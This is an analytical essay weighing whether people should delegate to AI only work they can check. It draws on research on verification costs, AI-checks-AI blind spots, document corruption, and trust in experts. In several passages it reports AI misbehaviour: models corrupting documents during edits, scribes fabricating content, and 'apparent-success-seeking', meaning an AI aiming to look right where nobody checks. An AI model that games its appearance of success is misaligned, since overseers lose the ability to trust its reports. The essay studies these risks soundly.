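# Whether AI delegation should be restricted to work whose results can be checked

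## What delegating to AI means and when a result can be checked

People and firms now delegate whole tasks to AI systems, such as rewriting a program, summarising a set of papers or drafting a recommendation for a board. Most of these systems are large language models, the text-generating software behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. They work quickly and cheaply, but some of their mistakes look like good work. The person who receives the result can easily find the mistakes in some tasks, but often can't in a strategy memo or a research judgment, at least not before acting on it. People disagree about whether to delegate such hard-to-check work at all.

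Delegation here means handing an AI system a task and using its result without redoing the work. This includes having a model draft a contract, correcting two clauses and signing it, but not asking a model for a sum and then working it out by hand. Researchers define delegation differently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats it as a series of decisions about who does a task, in which authority, responsibility and accountability are also transferred. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) considers a narrower case, in which a worker has a model edit documents, may lack the expertise or time to review the changes, and so has to trust it. The broader definition suits the dispute better because it covers users whether or not they review the result, and whether to require that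 review is part of what people disagree about.

Work is checkable when the person responsible for it can judge whether the result is right reliably, in time, and with clearly less effort than doing the work would take. A skim that catches half the errors is not reliable, a verdict that comes after the money has been spent is not in time, and a check that amounts to redoing the job saves no effort. Whether work is checkable also depends on who is responsible for it. For example, a tax lawyer may be able to check tax advice that her client has to trust.

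Users seem to apply something like this test without being prompted. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of its AI model, Claude. One called it amazing "for everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort."

### The gap between doing and checking

The generation-verification gap is the difference between the time and effort needed to produce a result and the time and effort needed to check it, and either can be larger. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of both in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no gap because the checker has to repeat the addition. A diet of only bison and broccoli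 takes a moment to propose but would take years to test on a general population.

The diet differs from the other two examples because Wei compares the years of testing with the moment it takes to state a diet, not with the work of finding one that works. Finding one would include much the same testing, so measured against the full job, the diet looks more like the long sum, which takes about as much work to check as to do. This matters for delegation because a language model can produce a diet, a hypothesis or a market strategy in seconds, and a user may take it for finished work when nobody has tested it yet.

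Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. He uses them to support what he calls verifier's law, the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
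4. Low noise: the verdict of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the checker can rank many solutions to one problem by quality.

The list is about training, where a model makes a great many attempts, so it includes properties an employer doesn't need. If a review takes two days and the work would have taken three months, the work is checkable, though it fails the second property badly. Someone with a single report to approve doesn't have to rank a thousand versions of it. Only objective truth and low noise also apply to delegation.

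Checking can also be easier for the trainer than for the user. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of competition mathematics. A trainer with the answer key can mark any solution immediately. Without the key, checking a solution is almost as hard as producing it, because a final answer alone offers very little to check. People with a real problem have no key, since they are using the model to find the answer. So a task that can be checked during training may be uncheckable for the people who later use the model.

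### Why some results resist checking

Some results can be checked only later. Ground truth, the fact that settles whether a result was right, may be available immediately, after years, or never. For example, a forecast of next spring's sales can't be confirmed today, but anyone can look up the answer by summer. The delay does harm when a decision has to be made before the ground truth is available.

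Other results can be checked immediately, but checking them takes as much work as producing them. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a short taxonomy, puts translation in this group, on the ground that a checker can only be sure of a paragraph by translating it. Its other example is a model that reads one number out of an irregular table in each of a million PDF files. Each check is easy, but a person who opens the file, finds the table and reads the number has done the model's job for that file. Checking a random sample would give a decent estimate of the error rate, but it would leave the wrong numbers from the unsampled files uncorrected.

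Whether a result can be checked sometimes depends on who is checking it. A security engineer whom Anthropic interviewed described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a very talented junior engineer might suggest. Seeing the problem took experience, and someone without it would probably have accepted the solution. A better-qualified checker can solve this, but the checking takes up an expert's time.

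On some kinds of work, competent judges disagree about what is good. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, and expect such tasks to need a person to specify what they value, followed by several rounds of feedback. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI to do AI safety research, defines "fuzzy tasks" as those that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The judges of such a task could all agree and all be wrong, which is worse than disagreement because disagreement is at least visible.

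Large pieces of work are also hard to check because a flaw could be anywhere in them. Laban and colleagues had 19 models carry out long series of edits on real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They paired every edit with an instruction that reversed it, so a perfect model would return the original document, and they counted any difference as damage. After 20 edits, the strongest models tested, which were leading models of early 2026, had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. The errors were sparse but severe. A severe error can be a small change in the text, as when 200 grams of butter in a recipe becomes 800. The figure comes from a simulation with irrelevant documents mixed in, and newer models may do better. The researchers could count the errors only because they had built a way to reverse each task, which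 someone who asks a model to reorganise a ledger normally doesn't have.

Omissions from a result are harder to find than errors in it. *One note in three* (2026) covers three AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. A verification panel reviewed alleged errors in the notes and confirmed 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses or measured values (37 of 115), 24.6% of the alleged fabrications and 6.1% of the alleged omissions. Some of that difference may only mean that the allegations of omission were weaker. The paper's explanation is that a dose is a number that is either right or wrong, whereas confirming an omission requires judging what the note should have contained.

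A rarer obstacle is that the decisive test would itself be dangerous, which *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls "unsafe to verify." For example, releasing a superhumanly capable AI system and waiting to see if a catastrophe follows is not a safe way to find out whether the system is safe.

### Four tasks

Real assignments usually run into several of these obstacles at once, in different proportions. Four examples cover most of the range.

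Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language so that it behaves as before, and the result can largely be checked if the program has a full test suite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a port of Bun, a widely used tool that Sumner created for running JavaScript programs. In 11 days in May 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 turned 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The change added over a million lines, far more than any reviewer could read closely, so he relied mainly on Bun's test suite, a collection of automatic tests with over a million assertions about what Bun should do. Other copies of Claude also reviewed the new code. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on every platform, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.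 He could therefore check most of Bun's behaviour as fast as a computer could run the tests.

Bun's port to Rust was about as checkable as large work gets, but the tests covered only most of it and missed some faults. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, features that worked before the port and broke after it, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust leaves that kind of line out of the version that ships to users, so a feature broke there while it still worked in the developers' own build. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not neutral, but reporting regressions goes against his interest, which makes that part of his account more credible.

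Checking a literature review means confirming that each cited work exists, that it supports the sentence citing it, and that the sentence doesn't overstate the finding or drop its uncertainty. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for teaching students to audit AI output in science, lists these failures and has students check for them using the biomedical database PubMed, publishers' records and the papers themselves. Confirming that a paper exists takes about a minute, but confirming that it supports the claim means reading at least part of it, which takes a long time for a review with two hundred citations. These checks can begin as soon as the review is written, because the papers are already published. The only sure way to find out whether the review left out an important paper is to repeat the search. *DeepFact* (2026) concludes that even expert verification is unreliable, after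 a test in which PhD-level specialists checked AI-written research reports containing hidden claims with known answers.

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances asks an AI for a memo on whether to start selling in Brazil. A colleague can compare the memo's market size with official statistics, redo the arithmetic, look up the import duties, and read the argument for gaps. None of that settles whether the firm should go. If it does, the results will take a few years to appear and will also depend on exchange rates, luck and the quality of the local manager. If it stays out, nobody will learn what would have happened. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks in a grid by how novel they are and how far a machine can check them. It puts product strategy in the hardest group, where a person has to both specify the work and verify it. The grid also shows that a task's difficulty is separate from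 how easily it can be checked. A novel algorithm with a test suite is hard to write but easy to check, while a standard report is easy to write but still needs a human reader.

Suppose an AI model proposes that a laboratory spend its next few years studying one possible cause of a disease. Somebody can check whether others have already tried this, whether the methods exist and roughly what it would cost. The more important question is whether the research is worth pursuing, and good scientists disagree about that. It may take a decade to find out. Even then, a failure could mean that the idea was bad or that the experiments were poor, and if nobody pursues the idea, nobody learns whether it was worth pursuing.

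### Work that somebody could check and work that somebody did

A result that can be checked may still go unchecked. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials for a university course, makes the check part of the definition. Its materials must come from the course's own documents, a named expert must check them before release, and a label must disclose both the AI origin and the check. Limiting the model to known documents makes the expert's job finite, because the expert only has to compare the text with those sources. According to the paper, verification moves work to the expert rather than removing it.

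Surveys of delegation tend to blur the distinction between work that can be checked and work that is checked. More than half of the Anthropic staff who answered a 2025 survey said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. The company notes that some may have meant work that needs no verification and others work that needs only light oversight, so the figure doesn't show how much went unchecked. A rule that requires only that results be checkable would let a firm check nothing. If people act on a wrong result because nobody noticed the error, the damage is the same whether checking was impossible or skipped.

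### The three positions

Supporters of a checkable-only rule hold that people should delegate a task to AI only if they can check the result. Their opponents answer that much valuable work is hard to check, that people already entrust such work to doctors, lawyers and advisers, and that AI systems can be fit to do some of it too. Supporters of a stakes rule would require more checking before AI may do the work as the potential harm from an error becomes larger and less reversible.

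Tomašev and colleagues come close to restricting delegation to checkable work. Under their "contract-first decomposition," a delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be precisely verified, and otherwise keeps splitting it into smaller tasks until something like a unit test or a formal proof can cover each one. But they accept that some work, such as open-ended research, is hard to verify, and say it calls for highly trusted delegates or expensive oversight. They also want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as executing a financial trade or deleting a database, than on drafting an email.

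## The case for delegating only work that can be checked

The basic argument for delegating only checkable work is that people can't correct work they can't judge, and they learn nothing from it about how far to trust the next piece, yet they still have to answer for it if it goes wrong. The same is true of work by people, but an AI model can produce plausible work much faster than anyone can examine it. Two papers from February 2026 develop the argument furthest. Tomašev and colleagues offer a procedure for handing out work, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the economics of what happens when nobody can afford to check it.

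### Splitting work into checkable pieces

In contract-first decomposition, a delegator keeps splitting a task until every piece can be verified. The two sides agree on the checks before work starts, as a client and builder do with inspections. Tomašev and colleagues accept several kinds of check. The delegator, who may be a person or another AI system, can inspect the result directly, as with code that comes with test cases, or pay an outside expert to audit it. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data, but not that it was the right program to run. Several AI agents can judge the same result, with a reward for those that vote with the majority. Payment stays in escrow until the delegator or an authorised third party approves the work.

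No test can show whether the appliance maker should enter Brazil, so the manager splits the memo into the size of the market, the cost of getting a blender into a Brazilian shop, the competition, the likely sales and the recommendation. The market size and import duties are easy to look up. The other costs become a set of freight quotes and a spreadsheet, which a colleague can test with made-up inputs. The competition becomes a list of brands and prices to compare with a sample of retailers' websites. The manager can give these three parts to an AI.

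The sales forecast is harder to split into parts that can be checked. The manager can split off a survey, then confirm that it reached a thousand households and that the AI added up the answers correctly. But the survey records what people say they would buy, and somebody has to judge how far to believe them. Splitting that judgment only produces smaller judgments, such as how far rivals would cut their prices or where the exchange rate will go.

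After splitting up the work, the manager still has to make the forecast, weigh the risks and make the recommendation. She is also responsible for how the work is split. If nobody thought to ask whether a local rival was about to open a factory, every piece could pass its check and the memo could still mislead. The same problem arises when a literature review misses a paper.

How much is lost under the rule therefore depends on how much of the value is in the work that can't be checked. For the memo, the AI would still work most of the hours, and the people who have to live with the decision would do the judging, which many firms would consider sensible. Much more would be lost for the research direction, because the checkable parts may be a few days' work and almost all the value is in the judgment.

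Tomašev and colleagues base their exception for highly trusted agents largely on a verified record of past tasks. But such a record mostly covers tasks that somebody could judge, so it is only indirect evidence of how an agent will perform on tasks that nobody can judge. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy work, and they suggest credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. This might work for translation, but few past cases of market-entry strategy would have outcomes clear enough to support a credential.

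Their treatment of subjective work is even looser. The system assumes that the agent succeeded unless the delegator challenges the result within a set period and posts a bond. This protects delegators only against errors they notice.

Six months later, one of the three researchers co-wrote a Google Cloud post restating the rule for business customers. In *How agents can delegate better*, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) still tell the coordinating AI to keep splitting work until each piece is simple enough to verify. However, they concede that a plan in which everything can be graded "may not always be possible to achieve." They recommend human expert judgment for the remaining pieces, and think finding those pieces is a good way to learn where people's time is best spent.

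So February's binding condition had become an aim by August. Google Cloud sells AI agents, which gives it a reason to prefer the softer version, but the February paper already contained the exception for trusted agents. Under the August version, an AI could draft the Brazilian sales forecast and an experienced export manager could assess it. That would satisfy a rule limiting delegation to checkable work only if the manager's assessment were reliable, and Tomasev and Yadav don't address how a firm would know whether it was.

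### What a check costs

Catalini and colleagues, at MIT, Washington University in St. Louis and UCLA, consider a whole economy in which AI systems can do more than people can afford to check. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify is:

*expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience*

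The feedback delay is the time until the true outcome is known, which ranges from milliseconds for an error in a program to years for a venture capital investment. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it.

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. Under the formula, checking a memo costs $10 if the truth takes an hour to appear. If it takes three years, or about 6,000 working hours, the check costs $60,000, even if the expert reads the memo in an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known, and that the firm is paying for somebody to underwrite the result. This makes their cost to verify more like an insurance premium than a reviewer's fee. But an insurer would also want to know how likely the memo is to be wrong and how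 much the firm could lose, and their cost formula includes neither.

Hiring more experienced experts doesn't necessarily make checking cheaper. If doubling an expert's experience more than doubles their wage, checks by more experienced experts cost more.

Catalini and colleagues treat AI work as safe to use when automating a task costs less than the human wage and verifying it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most a firm would pay to check the task. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions. The two conditions also divide tasks into four zones.

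| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Is a check within budget? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Porting Bun, as far as the tests reach |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A cheap AI recommendation on Brazil that the firm accepts |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a boiler |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Choosing a research direction, if AI can't do it well |

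Neither condition depends on whether checking takes less effort than doing the work. A task could therefore fall in the safe zone even if checking it takes more effort than doing it by hand, as long as the budget is large enough. That task wouldn't be checkable in the sense used here, and delegating it would save no effort.

The port of Bun fits the safe zone best, though the two papers would describe its tests differently. Tomašev and colleagues treat a passed unit test as a standard example of verification. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can run as part of doing the work, and use "verification" only for checking what the automatic checks miss. The automatic checks missed Bun's 19 regressions, so the feedback delay for those features lasted until somebody noticed that something had stopped working.

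The same literature review can fall into different zones depending on its use. The publisher of a clinical guideline would probably pay someone to check two hundred citations, but a student collecting background reading wouldn't.

Parts of the memo fall in different zones. Catalini and colleagues describe a junior analyst's market research as largely measurable, with almost immediate feedback, and corporate strategy as prohibitively expensive to audit. They are less clear about whether strategy is cheap to automate. They use it as an example of a complex task, which should make automation expensive, but they also warn that such work is "dangerously easy to fake." Both can be true, because a model can write a persuasive recommendation for a few dollars without finding a good one. The recommendation enters the Runaway Risk Zone when the firm treats a persuasive recommendation as a good one.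 The same applies to the research direction, since waiting a decade to check it would exceed almost any budget.

### Why firms would skip the check

A firm has reason to pay for a check only if the check costs less than the losses it would spare the firm itself. Suppose a check on an AI-written software component costs $500 and catches every serious flaw. One component in fifty has such a flaw, which does $100,000 of damage, mostly to customers. Without the check, the average damage is $2,000 per component, so the check is worth making. But if the firm bears only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $200, and it saves money by skipping the check.

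Catalini and colleagues derive this result in general form. A firm's budget for checking rises with the share of the harm it bears, and falls towards the minimum as that share approaches zero. They call the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty output looks like a finished product until the feedback delay has passed.

Competition makes the problem worse in their account. A firm that checks carefully also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that its rivals can use for free. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, cheap unchecked work drives out checked work. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same in markets where AI agents compete on price and speed, and propose "safety floors," meaning compulsory checks for work such as financial transactions and handling health data. If this reasoning is right, a checkable-only rule that one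 firm adopts alone probably won't last, because competitors will undercut the firm. This reasoning supports laws and liability more than company policy.

The reasoning applies less well to the Brazilian memo. The appliance maker would bear most of the loss if the expansion failed, so it already has a good reason to check, though the employee who ordered the memo may not. But no check the firm can buy will settle the question before it has to decide.

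The model also covers the supply of people who can check. Experts gain experience by doing the work. In the simplified version, experience eventually settles at the amount of practice people get divided by the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over routine work and nothing replaces the practice, experience falls, checking becomes more expensive and the verifiable share shrinks. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop." They add that experts' corrections become training data, which makes the experts' own work cheaper to automate.

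This is a problem for the checkable-only rule as well as an argument for checking. The rule gives AI checkable work, which is often the work beginners learn from. An analyst who never compiles market figures may never become an export manager who can judge a sales forecast. Catalini and colleagues would replace the lost practice with AI-generated simulations. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that they would otherwise assign to AI, even though this is less efficient. A firm that followed the rule for long would need to do something similar or gradually lose the ability to check AI's work.

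### Using AI to check AI

In the model, the cost of AI verification falls towards zero as computing power grows, so firms use it to replace expensive human checking and the verifiable share appears to rise. Catalini and colleagues doubt this improvement because an AI worker and an AI checker with similar designs and training are likely to make the same mistakes.

The number of errors that go undetected depends on how much the checker's mistakes overlap with the AI's. Suppose an AI gets 10 results in 100 wrong. A checker that makes independent mistakes and misses one error in ten leaves one undetected, while a checker that shares most of the AI's blind spots and misses eight in ten leaves eight. Either way, the firm sees a completed check and may rely on the results more than it would have without one.

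Catalini and colleagues represent this overlap as a multiplier on how fast AI behaviour drifts away from what people intend. They assume the multiplier is much larger than one but don't estimate it. It is probably smaller when the checker is a different model, or when it can run the code or open the cited paper instead of rereading the same text. Tomašev and colleagues are more willing to use AI judges and suggest that majority voting could make them more robust, but they also warn about depending on a small number of underlying models. If the judges in a vote share a blind spot, the majority will be wrong and will still receive the reward.

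### Whether unchecked work adds nothing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* presents a theoretical model and no measurements of its own. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the feedback delay or the verification budget for any real task, and the curves in their charts are illustrations. Their historical parallels are the 2010 Flash Crash in US share prices, the losses of Zillow's algorithmic home-buying business and the 2021 failure of the Texas power grid. These show that hidden risks can build up while the figures look good, but none involved a language model, and the Texas case was about the design of an electricity market.

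They also observe that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits their theory, but it fits Wei's verifier's law equally well, since AI is also easier to train on such tasks.

The assumption that matters most for the checkable-only rule is in how they count useful work. They add human hours to AI labour multiplied by the verifiable share:

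*useful measurable work = human hours + (verifiable share × AI labour)*

In the model, unverified AI work therefore counts as zero, however good it is. The harm it does is a separate quantity, equal to AI labour × (1 − verifiable share) × (1 − alignment). Alignment is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the AI's behaviour matches what people intend. If alignment is perfect, unverified work does no harm, but it still adds nothing.

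The restriction can't be right for every kind of work. Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 customer emails and nobody checks the result. It sorts 950 correctly, saving a minute on each, and 50 incorrectly, losing five minutes on each. The firm saves 700 minutes overall, and it would save time as long as the AI misfiled fewer than one email in six.

A supporter of the rule could reply that the firm doesn't know its error rate until somebody checks. Checking a sample of the emails would let the firm estimate that rate, and it would then have a good reason to use the rest unchecked. The reply is much stronger for the Brazilian memo, because the firm enters Brazil only once, so there is no batch to sample. A record of good work on checkable tasks might also mislead the firm if AI systems tend to aim at looking right where nobody can check, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking.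 Cautiously valuing work at zero is defensible when nobody can estimate its error rate, but not for all unchecked work.

The formula also counts human hours in full, whether or not anybody checks the work. A consultant's unchecked market research adds to useful work in the model, while the same research from an AI adds nothing. Catalini and colleagues give a reason to value the person, who can hold a licence, owe a duty to the client and take responsibility for the outcome. That is a reason to want somebody accountable, but it doesn't show that the consultant's research is more likely to be right.

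### Strict and loose versions of the rule

Under the strictest version, nobody uses AI for work they can't check. The appliance maker would let an AI collect the duty rates but wouldn't ask it for a sales forecast. This rule is simple to state and fairly simple to enforce. It also rules out some harmless uses, such as asking a model for objections to the plan, even though the managers could assess those objections themselves.

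Neither of the February papers goes this far. Tomašev and colleagues make an exception for trusted agents, and Catalini and colleagues would cap the amount of unverified work instead of banning it. Their cap limits the AI labour in use to a fixed risk budget divided by (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share). With a risk budget of 1, an alignment score of 0.9 and half the work verifiable, the limit is 20 units of AI labour. If the verifiable share rises to 0.9, the limit rises to 100. A firm that can check more of its work can therefore use more AI.

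A looser version of the rule lets people use AI on uncheckable work only to produce drafts. The AI could write the sales forecast, but the export manager would treat it as raw material and reach her own conclusion. If she does, she hasn't delegated the work in the sense used here, because she has redone the part that matters. If she reads the forecast, finds it reasonable and signs it, she has delegated the judgment. Outsiders can't easily tell which she did. The acknowledgements in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* thank four chatbots for "scalable execution," and its three human authors say that they supplied the intent and the verification, but readers can't check this. A firm could ask the export manager to write down her own estimate before she opens the AI's. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring experts to give a detailed rationale with each judgment.

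The loosest version of the restriction lets people rely on an AI's uncheckable work but gives the AI no authority to act on it. The AI could recommend a trade, but a person would have to place it. Tomašev and colleagues propose something close to this for high-stakes areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. An agent there would get access for one task at a time and, where appropriate, only after a person had approved it. An agent could have standing permission for routine, reversible tasks.

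Withholding authority helps when the danger is something the AI might do, such as deleting a database. It does little about the Brazilian memo, where the harm would come from directors who believed the AI's forecast and opened the office. Approval can also become a formality. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without real thought, and that firms may keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame for results that person doesn't control.

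## The case for delegating work that cannot be checked

People who oppose limiting AI delegation to checkable work argue that the limit would rule out AI's help with much of the most valuable work there is. They also argue that people already rely on doctors and advisers whose work they can't judge, so refusing to rely on AI for the same reason seems arbitrary. This second argument depends on whether the things that make it reasonable to rely on doctors and advisers have any counterpart for AI.

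### How much valuable work is hard to check

In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive gave three examples of hard-to-verify tasks: planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and writing a novel. Amodei put the chance of AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and named such tasks as his one fundamental doubt. He still expects AI to manage them, because he already sees skills carrying over from checkable tasks to others. He runs a company that sells AI, and his claim that skills carry over needs separate evidence. But if he is right, a rule that kept AI away from all three tasks would forgo large benefits.

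The three tasks are hard to check for different reasons. A novel takes only a few evenings to read, but good readers disagree about novels. A laboratory can test whether a gene-editing method cuts DNA in the right place, but nobody could have checked in advance whether an odd feature of bacterial immune systems deserved years of study. Engineers can simulate and test most parts of a Mars mission, but only the flight tests the whole plan. All three tasks contain checkable pieces, which a firm that followed Tomašev and colleagues could still give to an AI, but it would lose AI's help with the judgments that connect them.

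Nobody seems to have measured what share of paid work lacks a quick check. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it would be to train AI on work tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's repeated attempts. Verification was one of the two lowest-scoring of its eight dimensions. That suggests checks are often missing, but the index covers checks used in training, and an employer's checks may be easier or harder. Bouquet (2026) estimates that tasks exposed to software built on language models account for about 52% of the wage bill, but that figure doesn't show how many of the tasks can be checked.

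*The Backstory Behind "The Distillation of Work"* describes how the company Seampoint sorted tasks by how readily firms could give them to AI. Checking was trivial for 90% of the tasks it rated ready for immediate use. For 73% of the tasks it rated most resistant, checking took about as much effort as doing the work, or more. These are shares of Seampoint's own categories, so they can't show how much of the economy's work is uncheckable. The investment firm Wing VC writes in *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* that most valuable work isn't easily verifiable, but it offers no estimate. The claim is plausible, but there is currently no data to settle whether restricting AI to checkable work would forfeit a twentieth of its value or half.

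### Why people rely on work they can't judge

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after receiving it, an idea Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. A driver who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) gives financial, medical and legal services as examples, and cites field studies that found widespread overcharging and inadequate treatment. People still use doctors and mechanics because, for most of them, the alternative is an untreated illness or a broken car.

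The philosopher John Hardwig argued that this kind of reliance can be rational. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he says that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can rationally believe it if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if they couldn't follow the evidence. Hardwig himself believes in relativity although, after a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus," he doubts that he could ever assess the case for it. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred.

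Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. The physicists spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. No single person could have redone the work, and the result would have been obsolete by the time anyone finished. If relying on unchecked work were irrational, most of modern science would be irrational too.

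This argument is harder to apply to AI. Hardwig's layperson needs good reasons to think that the expert has carried out a sustained inquiry. A consultant who spends three months studying the Brazilian market leaves evidence of the work, such as meetings, invoices and difficult questions. An AI might read hundreds of documents before it recommends entering Brazil, or it might write the same recommendation in ten seconds, and the manager may not be able to tell which from the memo. A log of the documents it opened would help, but would show little about how well the AI used them.

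The second difficulty is that Hardwig's experts work among peers. He lets a layperson refuse to defer to an expert who has a personal interest, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He says bias matters less between experts because they can test one another's arguments and will find it. A memo that an AI writes for one manager may never reach anyone who can test its arguments. The firm could pay an export specialist to review it, but then the memo would be work that is checked.

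The management scholar William Ouchi asked how an organisation can direct work that it can't measure. His *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) sorts work by whether managers can measure the result and whether they know which steps produce it.

| Can managers measure the result? | Do they know the right steps? | Ouchi's example | How they can control the work |
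|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Apollo Moon programme | Measure the result or monitor the steps |
| Yes | No | Fashion boutique | Measure sales, profit and leftover stock |
| No | Yes | Tin can factory | Monitor the steps |
| No | No | Company research laboratory | Select people carefully and rely on shared values |

A laboratory discovery may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to prove its worth, and no set of rules leads to one. So the company hires a few people with long professional training and encourages practices, such as seminars and journal articles, that reward the right attitudes. Ouchi thinks measuring such work would do harm, because unreliable measures reward a narrow range of bad behaviour. That is a serious objection to giving AI only the measurable parts of research. A laboratory that did so might drift towards projects with quick, countable results because they would be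 much cheaper to run.

Ouchi's method works only under a demanding condition, though. People must "either be able to trust each other or to closely monitor each other," and an organisation can tolerate great uncertainty about performance only if its members want almost the same things. He adds that control through shared values copes badly with staff turnover, and that a group controlled this way can drift far off course before anyone corrects it.

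For AI, the counterpart of selection and professional training is the developer's training of the model, plus the customer's choice among a handful of models. Patel sees an advantage over hiring people, since a firm can hire "copies of a vetted AI model," whereas every new employee is a gamble. But the firm has to vet the model for how it behaves on work that nobody checks. A model that tends towards apparent-success-seeking fails Ouchi's condition on the work for which he requires it.

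### What would happen without the AI

Opponents of limiting AI to checkable work say that supporters of the rule should compare AI with the people who would otherwise do the work. Directors who can't verify an AI's memo on Brazil couldn't verify an analyst's memo either, and they have been acting on analysts' memos for decades. If the alternative to the AI is a person whose work also goes unchecked, the choice should depend on which of them makes fewer or less damaging mistakes. Supporters of the rule could still prefer the analyst for other reasons, such as being able to question her a year later, but not because the AI's memo can't be checked, since hers can't be either.

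Without AI, some of this work would not be done at all. A small charity can't afford a strategy consultant, and most tenants sign a lease without asking a lawyer to read it. A tenant who asks an AI about the lease can't judge whether the answer is complete, but an incomplete list of bad clauses may be better than none.

This comparison has to include what people stop doing once they have an AI's answer. Suppose half of all tenants would have asked a knowledgeable friend who spots 80% of bad clauses, and the other half would have asked nobody. Together they would have spotted 40%. If every tenant asks an AI instead, it has to spot more than 40% for tenants as a group to gain. An AI that spots 30% would help the tenants who would have asked nobody and hurt the others. It would also hurt anyone who would have refused to sign a lease they didn't understand but now feels reassured enough to sign.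 Similarly, without a memo the appliance maker might have tested the market by shipping a few hundred blenders to a distributor, but a confident memo could lead it to open an office instead.

### The safeguards around human experts

The analogy with doctors and lawyers is weaker if people trust them because of the institutions around them. The safeguards that seem to matter most are liability, licensing, reputation, second opinions and the expert's fear of losing a career. In 2026, AI has partial counterparts to some of these.

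Liability depends on who uses the AI. A business that puts an AI in front of its customers can be liable for what the AI tells them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm that buys an AI subscription for its own use is in a weaker position than that passenger. Vendors' standard terms typically disclaim the accuracy of the output and cap the vendor's liability, so the appliance maker bears the loss if the Brazilian venture fails.

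A company that acts on a bad strategy memo would probably bear the loss even if human consultants had written it. Consultants limit their liability by contract, and a court could not easily establish that a different recommendation would have done better. Strategy consultants don't need a licence either. Human consultants therefore lack the same safeguards that AI lacks, and the two are fairly comparable for this work. The gap is much wider for medical, tax or legal advice, because a professional owes the client a duty of care and usually carries insurance against breaching it.

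Liability only works if the error is eventually discovered, and Erlei and Meub note that an expert's fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove. Liability replaces a check before the decision with a check after the harm, so it suits tax advice, which an audit may test, much better than a choice of research direction that nobody ever tests.

Insurance could partly make up for the inability to check the work. Some insurers already sell cover for losses from AI errors, while some general liability insurers have moved to exclude such losses. An insurer needs to know only how often memos of a given kind cause losses and how large those losses are, even if nobody can tell whether a particular memo is right. It also has a reason to inspect AI systems and refuse to cover bad ones. But insurers make money by pooling risks that are mostly independent, and AI errors may not be. Suppose 1,000 firms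 each face a 1% chance of losing $1 million through a bad AI recommendation. The insurer's expected payout is $10 million, and if the errors are independent it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the firms use the same model and share the same flaw, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

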